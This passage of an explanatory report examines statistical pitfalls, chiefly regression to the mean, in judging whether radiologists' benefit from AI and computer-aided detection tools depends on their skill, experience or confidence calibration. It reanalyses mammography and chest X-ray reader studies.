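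Oldham's method relies on the two scores containing equal amounts of luck. Bad luck without the AI raises a reader's gain and lowers their average, while good luck with the AI raises both, so the effects cancel out. *An unbiased method of assessing the influence of baseline on change*, a guide from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, explains that the method amounts to comparing the variances of the two sets of scores. If weaker readers gain more, scores should vary less with the AI than without it.

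In the brain tumour study, the 11 radiologists' scores were about 79% as spread out with the AI as without it, which by Oldham's method suggests that weaker radiologists gained more. But with so few readers, the change in spread would be statistically significant only if the scores with and without the AI had a correlation of about 0.95 or higher.

Scores can also bunch together for other reasons. Goldsmith and colleagues acknowledge that Oldham's method doesn't address ceiling effects, and accuracy scores also vary less by chance as they approach 100%. Suppose an AI raises every reader's true accuracy by 5 points, from an average of 85% to 90%. With 30 cases, the variance due to chance falls from 42.5 to 30. Oldham's correlation would be about −0.11, even though every reader gained the same amount.

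Blomqvist's correction removes the bias from the raw slope. In the example where everyone defers 30% of the time, it turns −0.74 back into −0.30. But the result depends heavily on R. If the aid were useless and the true R were 0.37, researchers who assumed an R of 0.5 would get a corrected slope of −0.26, while those who assumed 0.3 would get +0.23, and the aid would seem to favour the strongest readers.

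A reader's accuracy score is an average over many cases, so researchers can estimate how much luck it contains, which they couldn't do with a single blood pressure reading. This estimate misses differences between a reader's good and bad days, so it will probably make the reliability of the scores, R, look too high.

Even with a good estimate of the error, the correction is imprecise. Fontanari and Santos found it unstable with fewer than about 50 subjects, because the formula divides by the estimated variance of true scores, which can come close to zero. Few reader studies have that many readers. The correction was still imprecise in their analysis of 111 birds, which related the shortening of telomeres (the protective caps on chromosomes) to their original length. The corrected slope was 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.32 to 1.08.

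### The dispute between Oldham's and Blomqvist's supporters

Critics of Blomqvist's correction argue that regression to the mean has sources other than measurement error. People also differ in how they respond to a treatment, and the critics say the correction ignores this.

Chiolero and colleagues tested the objection by simulating the body mass index of 500 children between the ages of 5 and 10. They set the true correlation between starting value and later change at 0.6 and ran each scenario 1,000 times. Oldham's method was biased in most scenarios, but Blomqvist's correction recovered the true correlation on average, whether the children's rates of change varied a little or a lot. This fits the algebra in Fontanari and Santos, where variation in individual responses drops out of the formula for the bias in the raw slope.

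Oldham's method and Blomqvist's correction disagree partly because they estimate different relationships. Suppose readers' true unaided accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, and their true gains vary by the same amount but are unrelated to skill. Even with no measurement error, Oldham's correlation would be 0.45, because readers who gain more tend to have a higher average across the two scores. The correlation correctly describes how gain relates to that average, but it doesn't show that skilled readers gain more. Blomqvist's correction is the better match for the question here, because it estimates how the response to AI varies with unaided accuracy.

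### Adjusting for a noisy baseline

Adjusting for baseline with analysis of covariance (ANCOVA) seems the natural way to test whether experience protects against automation bias, because it compares senior and junior readers with the same unaided score. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, recommend ANCOVA for randomised trials and show that the estimated group effect is the same whether the outcome is the final score or the change from baseline. Only the baseline coefficient differs, and it is exactly 1 lower when the outcome is the change. They assume that the difference between the groups is the same at every baseline score.

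In a randomised trial, any baseline difference between the groups is due to chance. But senior readers may really be more accurate than junior ones, in which case adjusting for a noisy baseline removes only part of the difference.

Suppose juniors have an average true accuracy of 75% and seniors 85%, the AI is useless, and R is 0.37 within each grade. Take a junior and a senior who both score 80% without the AI. The junior was probably lucky and the senior unlucky, so we should expect their true accuracies to be about 76.9% and 83.1%, respectively. When both read new cases with the AI, the senior will do better by 6.3 points on average. A researcher who adjusted for the unaided score would therefore find that seniors outperform "equally accurate" juniors when using AI, and might credit experience with protecting them.

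If the AI were harmful instead of useless, the same error would exaggerate any protective effect of seniority. In this example, comparing the two grades' average gains gives the right answer, because both are zero. The adjusted comparison is reliable only if researchers measure unaided accuracy on many more cases or correct the baseline coefficient for attenuation. Here, dividing that coefficient by R raises it from 0.37 to 1 and removes the false advantage.

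### Testing the raw slope against R − 1

Fontanari and Santos recommend leaving the raw slope uncorrected and testing whether it differs from R − 1 rather than from zero. They use a bootstrap, which draws many new samples at random from the original participants, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the slope each time. If R − 1 falls inside the middle 95% of those slopes, the data are compatible with no true relationship.

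Simulated blood pressure readings for 100 people illustrate regression to the mean. The treatment effect had no true relation to the starting pressure, yet the raw slope was −0.42, with a 95% interval from −0.57 to −0.29. An ordinary test would have found a highly significant relationship. But R was about 0.69, so measurement error alone would be expected to produce a slope of −0.31, which lies inside the interval.

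The method can be useful even when R is unknown. In a study of heat tolerance in 30 lizards, the raw slope was −0.87, with an interval from −1.26 to −0.42. Measurement error alone could explain the result only if R were below about 0.585. A reader study that published only two scores per person could report the same kind of threshold, and other researchers could judge whether an R that low was plausible.

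If we treat R as known, this test and Blomqvist's correction lead to the same conclusion, because the corrected slope is the raw slope plus a constant, divided by another constant. But the raw test doesn't estimate how strong the true relationship is. Its main benefit is that it avoids the unstable division in small samples, although R is itself hard to estimate with only a dozen readers.

Researchers can also measure the slope that chance alone would produce by testing people twice without treatment. *Many continuous variables should be analyzed using the relative scale* did this for drugs that prevent airway narrowing during exercise. Across four studies, 45 people had taken two exercise tests on a placebo, and the slope of change on baseline was −0.15. The slope with the drugs was −0.69, so regression to the mean could explain only a small part of it. The equivalent in a reader study is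 to have the same readers judge cases twice without the AI.

### Answers that change without any advice

The same problem affects single decisions. A harmful switch starts with a correct first answer, and some correct first answers are lucky. If readers judge the same cases again, some of those lucky answers will change to wrong ones, even without advice.

Suppose a consultant reads 200 cases, is certain to be right on 140 and has an even chance of being right on each of the other 60. On the first reading, the consultant gets 170 right and 30 wrong, an accuracy of 85%. On an unaided second reading, we would expect 15 of the correct answers to become wrong and 15 of the wrong ones to become right. A trainee is certain to be right on 80 cases, has an even chance on 80 and is always wrong on 40, which gives an accuracy of 60%.

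| | Consultant | Trainee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct first answers | 170 | 120 |
| Correct answers lost on rereading | 15 (9%) | 20 (17%) |
| Wrong first answers | 30 | 80 |
| Wrong answers corrected on rereading | 15 (50%) | 20 (25%) |

Neither reader's overall accuracy changes. But if the second reading had included an AI that everyone ignored, the trainee would seem almost twice as prone to harmful switches as the consultant, and the consultant would seem remarkably good at using the AI to correct mistakes.

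To estimate how many harmful switches wrong advice causes, researchers need to know how many correct answers the same readers would lose on an unaided reread. If a trainee gives up 30% of correct answers after wrong advice and 17% on rereading alone, the advice accounts for about 13 percentage points. A consultant needs a separate comparison, because the two readers lose correct answers on rereading at different rates.

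In the otitis media study, participants gave up 9% of their correct answers even when the AI agreed with them, which provides a partial check on how often answers change at random. The AI's agreement presumably made them more likely to keep an answer, so the rate might have been higher if they had reread the cases without it. The aneurysm study has no such check, but its main result is less vulnerable to regression to the mean because it compared all the residents' ratings of the wrongly marked segments, not just the ones that were correct at first. Random changes in both directions would tend to cancel out and could not easily explain such a large shift.

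Spontaneous changes are probably rarer when readers give both answers in one sitting, because they remember their first answer. But asking for a final answer may itself prompt them to look again, so the comparison group in that design should be asked to reconsider the case without advice.

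## Modelling an aid's effect by reader skill and case difficulty

If an aid has no effect on average, it may have changed nothing, or it may have helped some readers and harmed others. To tell which, researchers need to know which readers were skilled and which cases were hard. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues published an early analysis of this kind, *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), which estimated both from the readers' own answers rather than from job titles. They concluded that an aid for reading mammograms had helped weaker readers and harmed the best ones, the opposite of what we would expect if skill protected against automation bias.

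### The study they reanalysed

The data came from *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on screening mammography* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005). The study tested a computer-aided detection (CAD) tool, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on an image and leaves the reader to judge them. Fifty readers in English breast screening (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians) each read 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer. They read each mammogram once with the tool and once without, and decided each time whether to recall the woman for further tests.

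On average, the tool did not significantly change the readers' sensitivity or specificity. Radiologists and radiographers did not differ significantly either, and Taylor and colleagues found no evidence that the tool affected more and less able readers differently.

Individual decisions changed a good deal, though. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) compared 2,988 pairs of decisions, each pair made by the same reader on the same cancer.

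| Tool's output | Right without the tool, wrong with it | Wrong without the tool, right with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer marked correctly | 113 | 147 |
| Cancer not marked correctly | 89 | 73 |

Decisions tended to improve when the tool marked the cancer and to get worse when it didn't (p = 0.027, although the test ignores clustering). But readers missed 113 correctly marked cancers that they had recalled without the tool. Many of those changes were probably ordinary inconsistency between two readings. The tool's effect is therefore a small difference between two large numbers, so slight chance variation in how researchers group the readers could distort it.

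### How the model works

Povyakalo and colleagues gave each reader a skill score and each cancer a difficulty score:

skill = sensitivity + specificity − 1

difficulty = share of readers who missed the cancer without the tool.

A reader who recalls every woman has perfect sensitivity but a skill of 0, because they cannot distinguish cancers from healthy breasts. A reader who distinguishes them perfectly has a skill of 1. The 50 readers' skill ranged from 0.37 to 0.76 and averaged 0.57. Difficulty averaged 0.24, and every reader found 18 of the 60 cancers without help.

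The researchers then fitted one logistic regression to the unaided decisions and another to the aided ones. Each predicts the probability that a reader with a given skill will recall a cancer of a given difficulty. If s and d are skill and difficulty converted to a log-odds scale, the two models are

log-odds of recall without the tool = a₀ + a₁d + a₂d³ + a₃s² + a₄ds

log-odds of recall with the tool = b₀ + b₁d + b₂ds + b₃ds².

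A stepwise procedure selected these terms from a longer list, keeping a term only if it improved the fit enough to justify the added complexity. The terms that multiply d by s allow skill to matter more for some cancers than for others.

The tool's estimated effect is the probability of recall with the tool minus the probability without it. When a reader with a skill of 0.51 assesses a cancer of difficulty 0.28, the models predict a 66.3% chance of recall without the tool and 75.0% with it, a gain of 8.7 percentage points. When the most skilled reader (0.758) assesses a cancer of difficulty 0.50, the predicted chance falls from 73.5% without the tool to 51.0% with it, a loss of 22.5 points. Repeating the calculation for every combination of skill and difficulty maps where the tool seems to help or harm.

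Modelling an aid's effect by reader skill and case difficulty is more informative than comparing two job grades, because it uses the whole range of measured skill and can reveal an effect confined to hard cases.

### A small gain and a larger loss

Based on the map, Povyakalo and colleagues divided the readers at a skill of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.50. They then used the readers' actual decisions to calculate how sensitivity changed in two of the four resulting combinations.

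| Readers | Cancers | Sensitivity without the tool | Change with the tool (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 44 less skilled | 45 easier | 89.8% | +1.6 points (0.3 to 2.8) |
| 44 less skilled | 15 difficult | 29.3% | Not reported |
| 6 most skilled | 45 easier | 92.2% | Not reported |
| 6 most skilled | 15 difficult | 40.4% | −14.5 points (−25.7 to −3.4) |

They argue that the original study found no average effect because gains and losses cancelled out. Cancellation can hide an effect, but it seems to have hidden very little here. The gain was about 32 more correct decisions, and the loss was about 13 fewer. Across all the cancers, the paired decisions show a net improvement of 18 out of 2,988, or 0.6 percentage points. Without the best readers' losses, the improvement would still have been small, at about 1.0 point.

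The loss is large for the readers concerned, but it comes from only six people and 15 cancers. The researchers also chose both cut-offs after seeing the map, and the confidence intervals don't account for that choice.

The map is especially unreliable at its edges, where it depends on one or two readers. Povyakalo and colleagues fitted separate models to cancers that routine screening had detected and to interval cancers, which screening had missed. For the least skilled reader, the tool appears to reduce sensitivity by 30 percentage points on fairly easy screen-detected cancers and increase it by 27 points on equally easy interval cancers. Such a reversal is hard to explain as a real effect, and overfitting seems more likely.

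It is also unclear whether automation bias caused the best readers' loss. The tool correctly marked only 4 of the 15 difficult cancers, so the absence of a mark might have led skilled readers to dismiss cancers they would otherwise have recalled. But these readers showed no significant change on the cancers the tool had failed to mark correctly. The largest estimated loss, 43 points, was for the most skilled reader on cancers the tool had marked correctly. Six readers are too few to establish the cause, but the results don't clearly suggest it was wrong advice.

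### How much could be regression to the mean?

Povyakalo and colleagues estimated each reader's skill from the same unaided readings they used to measure the tool's effect. Regression to the mean could therefore make the best readers seem to lose sensitivity with the tool even if it had no effect.

They reject this explanation because skill and unaided sensitivity were not significantly correlated (p = 0.08). This is a weak argument because the data are compatible with a moderate correlation. With 50 readers, this p-value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.49.

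More importantly, sensitivity is part of the skill score, so detecting a cancer by luck raises both. The overall correlation can still be weak, because readers who recall women more readily find more cancers but also recall more healthy women, which lowers their specificity. Differences in how readily readers recall women can hide this shared luck, but do not remove it.

The researchers' position has some merit, though, because their measure of skill also depends on 120 normal mammograms that play no other part in the analysis. The six best readers wrongly recalled at most 14% of healthy women on average, compared with 18% for all the readers. Since their high scores came partly from the normal mammograms, regression to the mean should be milder than if the researchers had ranked readers by sensitivity alone.

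A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, gives a rough bound on the effect of regression to the mean. Without the tool, the six best readers found 40.4% of the difficult cancers and the others found 29.3%. If that advantage was all luck, the six would fall to the others' level on a second reading, a drop of 11.1 points. Regression could then explain about 11 of the 14.5 points, or roughly 10 of the 13 lost decisions.

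The six readers probably did have some real advantage, so complete regression is an extreme assumption. But 11 points is not a strict upper limit, because the calculation ignores the choice of cut-offs, which may have picked out cases where the best readers were unlucky with the tool as well as lucky without it.

We can also roughly estimate how much luck affected the skill scores. Readers gave different answers on their two readings for 14% of the cancers and 18% of the normal mammograms. If all of those changes were due to chance, luck would account for about a third of the variance in skill scores. If about 30% of decisions on the difficult cancers changed between readings, the six best readers would each have detected nearly one extra difficult cancer by luck, which would have raised their sensitivity by about 6 points.

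On that estimate, more than half of the 14.5-point fall remains unexplained. But the reported interval starts at 3.4 points, so subtracting 6 points would leave an interval that includes zero. The study therefore does not establish the harm, though it may be real.

### Did the best readers simply have more to lose?

As with Readers A and B, a misleading aid can make skilled readers lose more correct answers than less skilled readers, even if everyone defers to it equally. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, goes further and argues that harm on difficult cancers must have fallen on the more sensitive readers, because the others were very unlikely to recognise those cancers anyway.

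The counts don't support this argument. The 44 less skilled readers made 193 of the 229 correct unaided decisions on difficult cancers, so as a group they had far more correct decisions to lose. The six best readers lost about 36% of theirs. If the others had lost the same share, they would have made about 70 fewer correct decisions. But the two reported changes add up to 19 (32 − 13) and the net improvement was 18, so the total change for the other two combinations was only about one decision.

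This pattern therefore cannot arise if all readers deferred to the tool equally. Either the tool affected the best readers differently, or much of their apparent loss was due to chance. The chapter does cite a similar result from outside medicine. In an experiment with spelling and grammar software, errors the software missed did more damage to the performance of people with better verbal skills.

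### Other tests of the same tool

The team had tried to avoid regression to the mean in an earlier analysis of the same study, *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008). They looked at the individual areas that readers had marked on each image, and calculated skill and difficulty from the aided and unaided readings together, much as Oldham's method uses the average of a reader's two scores.

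The most skilled 10–20% of readers still seemed to miss more cancerous areas of moderate difficulty when they used the tool. This is some evidence that regression to the mean does not fully explain the effect, but it is not an independent replication because the readers and mammograms were the same.

These were also areas that the tool had marked correctly. A skilled reader who dismissed one would be rejecting good advice, which is a different problem from following bad advice. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the marks may have distracted these readers, or that after so many false marks the readers had learned to be *less* suspicious of a doubtful area when the tool marked it. The tool put at least one mark on about 99 of the 120 normal mammograms, so readers had good reason to discount its marks.

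*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) provides evidence from a separate set of 60 mammograms, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the tool had missed. Twenty readers saw the mammograms with the tool's output and 19 others saw them without it. After the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on a mammogram, average sensitivity was 61% with the tool and 73% without it. The gap was wider for cancers on images that the tool had left unmarked (33% with the tool and 54% without it).

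This looks like the omission side of automation bias, with readers taking the absence of a mark as reassurance. But the researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, since they planned the unaided group only after seeing the first group's poor results. The aided readers also did worse on correctly marked cancers (81% against 90%) and better on healthy women (90% against 86%). Neither difference was statistically significant, but together they raise the possibility that the aided group was simply more reluctant to recall anyone. The researchers did not break the results down by skill, so we can't tell whether the aid harmed the best readers most.

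### Using the method again

Studies of newer AI could use the same approach. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, AI raised sensitivity by 4.7 percentage points for junior residents and 8.7 points for senior residents, but the 2.0-point gain for consultants was not statistically significant. The consultants might all have gained a little, or some might have gained while others lost. Averages by job title can't distinguish these possibilities, but a model of reader skill and case difficulty could, given enough consultants.

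To test whether an aid harms skilled readers, researchers would need split sampling, cut-offs fixed in advance and many more than six highly skilled readers. Instead of treating observed scores as exact, they could use item response theory, which, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains, estimates ability and difficulty together from the same table of answers. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, needs only one number for each reader and one for each case:

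log-odds of a correct answer = reader's ability − case's difficulty.

Researchers could add a term for the aid's effect to the model and let that effect vary with reader ability and case difficulty. Because the model accounts for uncertainty in each reader's estimated ability, a reader who finds one or two extra cancers by luck would have less influence on the result.

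## What the largest chest X-ray dataset shows

The apparent harm to the best mammogram readers was based on only six people. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. The data are public as Collab-CXR. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) calls it the largest known dataset in radiology for comparing people working with AI to people alone or AI alone.

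Two later papers used the data to test whether a radiologist's gain with AI depends on experience or unaided accuracy. One found that neither was a reliable predictor. The other found that less accurate radiologists gained more, but this was clear only after accounting for their confidence.

### The experiment

The X-rays came from 324 former patients at Stanford's hospitals. In half of the experimental conditions, the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. They used a slider to report the probability of each possible finding. For 15 findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, they sometimes also saw an AI's probability.

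The researchers used three designs:

| Design | Radiologists | Patients per radiologist | Readings with and without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 159 | 60 | Different patients |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | The same patients, in sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | The same patients, always without AI first |

Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital to read every case and estimate the probability of each finding. They averaged the five estimates and counted a finding as present if the average was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this dataset therefore means agreement with the averaged judgment of those five experts.

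The AI's measured performance depends on whose readings set the standard. Judged against the experts' readings, it distinguished patients with a finding from those without one better than 78% of the radiologists did. When Agarwal and colleagues used the average reading of the other participants as the standard instead, the AI outperformed only 43% of the radiologists.

The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that gave probabilities without explanation. The experiment took place in the first five months of 2022, according to the trial's registration, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023). The size of the gains is therefore a poor guide to how much current systems would help radiologists.

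### How radiologists weighed the AI against their own judgment

The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, although the radiologists moved their own probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions improved performance when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and worsened it when the AI was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

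To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own opinion:

log-odds with the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds without the AI.

A radiologist who combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment perfectly would have b = 1 and d = 1. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI (b) much less weight than their own judgment (d).

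Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a finding, and the AI provides independent evidence that should quadruple the odds. The correct probability is then 50%, but the model predicts that the radiologist will report about 30%.

The radiologists also seemed to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. If the AI's prediction in the example rests entirely on a shadow the radiologist has already considered, the correct probability is still 20%, but the radiologist will report 30% because they have counted the shadow twice. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of readings, radiologists who made this mistake would adjust their answer in the wrong direction. In those readings, the AI increased the radiologists' average error by 4.2 percentage points.

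Agarwal and colleagues call a b smaller than d "automation neglect" and a b larger than d "automation bias". Automation bias usually means following an AI into an error, which a radiologist can do even while giving the AI too little weight overall, as in the shadow example. The result therefore doesn't rule out automation bias in the usual sense among these radiologists.

The weights are also averages, and individual radiologists differed. With the AI, 48% of them improved on the two broad findings that Agarwal and colleagues analysed.

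### Experience as a predictor

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tried to predict which radiologists would improve with AI assistance. They analysed 140 of the radiologists, 107 from the first design and all 33 from the second. This is the analysis used earlier to illustrate regression to the mean. Its main measure was absolute error (distance from the experts' average), so a positive gain means the AI reduced a radiologist's error.

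After an adjustment for luck, gains ranged from −1.3 to 1.4 points, while unaided errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2. Yu and colleagues used survey answers from 136 radiologists to compare the average gains of different groups.

| Comparison | Gain in first group | Gain in second group | p-value for difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 6 years of experience, or more | 0.204 | −0.002 | 0.381 |
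| Not a thoracic specialist, or a specialist | 0.066 | 0.121 | 0.808 |
| No previous use of AI tools, or some | −0.057 | 0.138 | 0.472 |
| Lower or higher predicted gain, using all three | 0.091 | 0.070 | 0.917 |

For the last row, Yu and colleagues fitted a model to half the radiologists and used it to predict the gains of the other half, then swapped the halves. The radiologists with higher predicted gains gained slightly less than the others. The results were similar when they measured performance with the area under the ROC curve.

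This is much better evidence than a comparison of three juniors with three seniors, but it doesn't rule out a meaningful effect of experience. The less experienced group gained 0.21 points more, and the p-value implies a 95% interval for that difference of about −0.25 to 0.67. Dividing the radiologists by their actual gains, as a perfect predictor would, produced a difference of 0.83 points, so experience could account for anywhere from none to a good deal of the variation.

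The participants were also professional radiologists, so the less experienced group probably included few people like the residents whom the AI misled in the aneurysm study. If most of the protection that experience provides develops during training, this comparison would miss it.

The meaning of "years of experience" isn't entirely clear either. Yu and colleagues report a median of 6 years, but Moehring and colleagues give an average of 22 for the full dataset. Since 68 radiologists had 6 years or less, the rest would have to average about 29 years or more for both figures to be right. That is possible, but the two papers may have defined experience differently.

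### Unaided error as a predictor

Unaided error did not reliably predict the gain with AI either, once Yu and colleagues used split sampling to remove the false slope. After correction for attenuation, each additional point of unaided error was associated with a gain 0.077 points larger (95% interval −0.097 to 0.251, p = 0.385).

Radiologists who were more accurate without the AI generally remained more accurate with it, so the AI did not eliminate differences in skill. A radiologist whose unaided error was one point larger than a colleague's had an error about 0.75 points larger with the AI (95% interval 0.57 to 0.93).

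These two slopes should add up to 1, because the gain is unaided error minus error with the AI, but they add up to 0.83. If the second slope is right, the first should be about 0.25, which is at the upper end of its interval. Chance could explain the mismatch, or the correction for attenuation may have been too small. In either case, the results don't rule out that weaker radiologists gained somewhat more.

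There are also signs that unaided error predicts gains on individual findings, although Yu and colleagues conclude that it predicts these poorly too. In their supplement, the slope for judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all is 0.179, which remains significant after correction for testing 15 findings (adjusted p = 0.038). The slope for lesions is 0.220 (p = 0.003). Its adjusted p-value in the supplement is 0.052, but it would also be significant under the usual form of that correction.

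According to the five experts, none of the 324 patients had a lesion. The radiologists with the largest unaided errors on that finding were therefore the ones who most overestimated its probability, and the AI seems to have made them overestimate it less. This improvement is real but narrow, and it is weak evidence about how less skilled radiologists use AI when an abnormality is present.

### The AI's own error

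The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered far more than anything Yu and colleagues knew about the radiologist:

| Distance of the AI's probability from the experts' average | Average gain (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| 0–20 points | 0.679 (0.492 to 0.865) |
| 20–40 points | −1.509 (−2.267 to −0.750) |
| 40–60 points | −3.556 (−4.878 to −2.235) |
| 60–80 points | −6.569 (−8.764 to −4.374) |
| 80–100 points | −16.845 (−24.288 to −9.403) |

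When the AI was badly wrong, it made radiologists' readings much worse, even though they gave it little weight on average. This is the dataset's most direct evidence of automation bias.

The last figure is less certain than the table suggests, because it comes from only 371 of about 215,000 readings. Each combination of patient and finding had about 44 readings on average, so those 371 probably cover only about eight combinations. A few unusually misleading X-rays could strongly affect the result.

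The effect also depended on whether the AI's prediction was too high or too low. All the predictions in the last row were too high. Predictions 20 to 40 points too high increased radiologists' error by 2.9 points, while predictions too low by the same amount reduced it by 2.7.

Even a very inaccurate prediction can still help if the radiologist is wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose the experts' average is 40%, the AI gives 10% and the radiologist would have said 70% alone. Moving towards the AI's prediction then brings the radiologist closer to the experts. Yu and colleagues caution that they used the AI's real predictions, so the X-rays it got wrong may have differed from the others in ways that affected the radiologists.

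### Adding confidence to the model

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data on all 227 radiologists and added a second characteristic, confidence calibration, which is how closely a person's average confidence matches their accuracy. If two radiologists are both right 90% of the time, one who is 91% confident on average is better calibrated than one who is 97% confident.

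The idea comes from an experiment by Andrew Caplin, Martin and colleagues, published in 2026 as *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. The letters stand for ability, beliefs and calibration. Online volunteers looked at photographs and estimated the probability that the person shown was over 21. Less accurate volunteers gained more from AI. Among equally accurate volunteers, those who were better calibrated gained more, perhaps because they could better tell when they needed help.

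To apply this to the radiologists, Martin converted each probability into a yes-or-no answer. A radiologist who reported a 10% chance of a finding, for example, had answered "no" with 90% confidence. Calibration is then

calibration = −|average confidence − accuracy|,

so zero is perfect and lower values are worse. The main model is

gain = constant + β₁ × accuracy + β₂ × calibration + adjustment for design + error.

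Martin also used split sampling. The gain here is in percentage points of accuracy and both predictors are in standard deviations, so β₁ is the difference in gain between radiologists who are equally well calibrated but one standard deviation apart in accuracy.

Average accuracy rose from 90.09% to 90.61% with the AI. More accurate radiologists seemed to gain less, but with accuracy as the only predictor, its coefficient was not quite statistically significant (−0.339, p = 0.052). When calibration was added as a second predictor, the coefficient was −0.685 for accuracy (p = 0.005) and 0.493 for calibration (p = 0.026).

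Calibration alone did not predict how much radiologists gained from AI (−0.009, p = 0.960). Agarwal and colleagues write that better-calibrated radiologists gain more, citing an earlier version of Martin's paper. In the November 2026 version, that is true only when comparing radiologists with similar accuracy.

### What the calibration result means

Calibration is partly calculated from accuracy, so the two predictors are closely related. Martin doesn't report their correlation, but the change in the coefficients when both are in the model implies that it is about 0.7. The model predicts the largest gains for radiologists with low accuracy and good calibration, but less accurate radiologists were usually worse calibrated, so there can't have been many in that group.

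The overlap also makes the calibration coefficient hard to interpret. If a radiologist is overconfident, their calibration is their accuracy minus their average confidence. Among overconfident radiologists with the same accuracy, better calibration therefore means lower confidence. The result could partly mean that less confident radiologists gain more from advice, whether or not they know when they need it.

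Lower confidence is probably not the whole explanation. Martin also tried net confidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy with the sign kept. If every radiologist had been overconfident, this would have given the same result with the sign reversed. The coefficient had the opposite sign, but it was smaller and not significant (−0.343, p = 0.121), so underconfident radiologists must have contributed to the main result.

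Luck in the accuracy scores could also produce a positive coefficient for calibration. If more accurate radiologists are generally more confident, their confidence is a clue to their true accuracy beyond what the noisy scores provide. Calibration would then appear to have an effect in the model even if only true accuracy mattered. A rough calculation suggests that this would explain about 0.1 of the 0.493 points. The calculation assumes that repeatability is 0.7, that accuracy and calibration scores are equally spread, and that every radiologist is overconfident.

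A perfect calibration score doesn't show that a radiologist knows when to overrule the AI. A radiologist who is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated by this measure but can't tell which answers are wrong.

Martin's measure of accuracy also has a problem, because most of the 15 findings were rare in these patients. The prevalence figures in Yu and colleagues' supplement average about 6%, so someone who answered "no" to everything would score about 94%, better than the average radiologist. A high score may therefore reflect reluctance to report findings as much as diagnostic skill, and some of the less accurate radiologists' gains may come from reporting fewer findings that the experts considered absent.

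### How well the result holds up

Martin reports many alternative analyses. The table gives those that matter most here, with p-values in brackets.

| Analysis | Accuracy | Calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 227 radiologists | −0.685 (0.005) | 0.493 (0.026) |
| 140-radiologist subsample | −0.431 (0.195) | 0.337 (0.246) |
| Design 1 only | −0.748 (0.061) | 0.481 (0.174) |
| Design 2 only | −0.412 (0.004) | 0.153 (0.302) |
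| Design 3 only | −0.697 (0.052) | 0.812 (0.009) |
| Equal weight for each radiologist | −0.704 (0.015) | 0.501 (0.054) |
| Calibration measured in ten probability bins | −0.655 (0.029) | 0.363 (0.238) |
| Other participants' readings as the standard | −0.746 (0.002) | 0.671 (0.001) |

The coefficient for accuracy is negative in every analysis Martin reports and significant in most of them. This makes it more plausible that less accurate radiologists really did gain more by this measure, with calibration held fixed.

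The evidence for calibration is weaker. Of the three designs, only the third gives a significant result on its own. In that design, radiologists always read the X-rays without the AI first, so their gain includes any benefit from a second look. Well-calibrated radiologists might be better at using a second look even without advice. The second design avoids this problem and gives a much smaller coefficient, but it included only 33 radiologists and could easily have missed a real effect.

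The ten-bin measure compares the probabilities radiologists reported with how often the findings were present. It is a more common way to measure calibration, and its coefficient is not significant. Martin did not preregister the analysis, and so also had some freedom to choose among measures.

### Why the two papers reach different conclusions

The two papers' results on unaided skill are more similar than their conclusions suggest. When skill is the only predictor, weaker radiologists gained slightly more in both papers, but neither result is significant at the 5% level.

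Adding calibration as a predictor makes the largest difference, doubling the coefficient for accuracy. This is because it accounts for less accurate radiologists' tendency to be poorly calibrated, which works in the opposite direction. Yu and colleagues did not include calibration in their model.

The samples also differ. Martin included 87 more radiologists, among them everyone in the third design. Yu and colleagues appear to have left out participants who were assigned a sequential presentation of the AI, judging by their analysis code. When Martin used a list of 140 radiologists supplied with that code, neither coefficient was significant. Martin could not confirm that these were exactly the radiologists Yu and colleagues analyzed, but the number of observations is the same (5,190). The estimates for this subsample are smaller and less precise than those for the full sample, so they neither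 confirm nor contradict Martin's main result.

Absolute error and yes-or-no accuracy can also rank radiologists differently. If the experts' average is 55%, a radiologist who reports 45% is only 10 points away but is wrong by Martin's measure, while one who reports 100% is 45 points away but is right.

Yu and colleagues corrected their slopes for attenuation, and Martin did not. With one predictor, this difference can't explain why one result is closer to significance than the other. The correction matters more with two correlated predictors, because chance error in measuring one can distort the coefficient of the other.

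### Net gain is not deference to wrong advice

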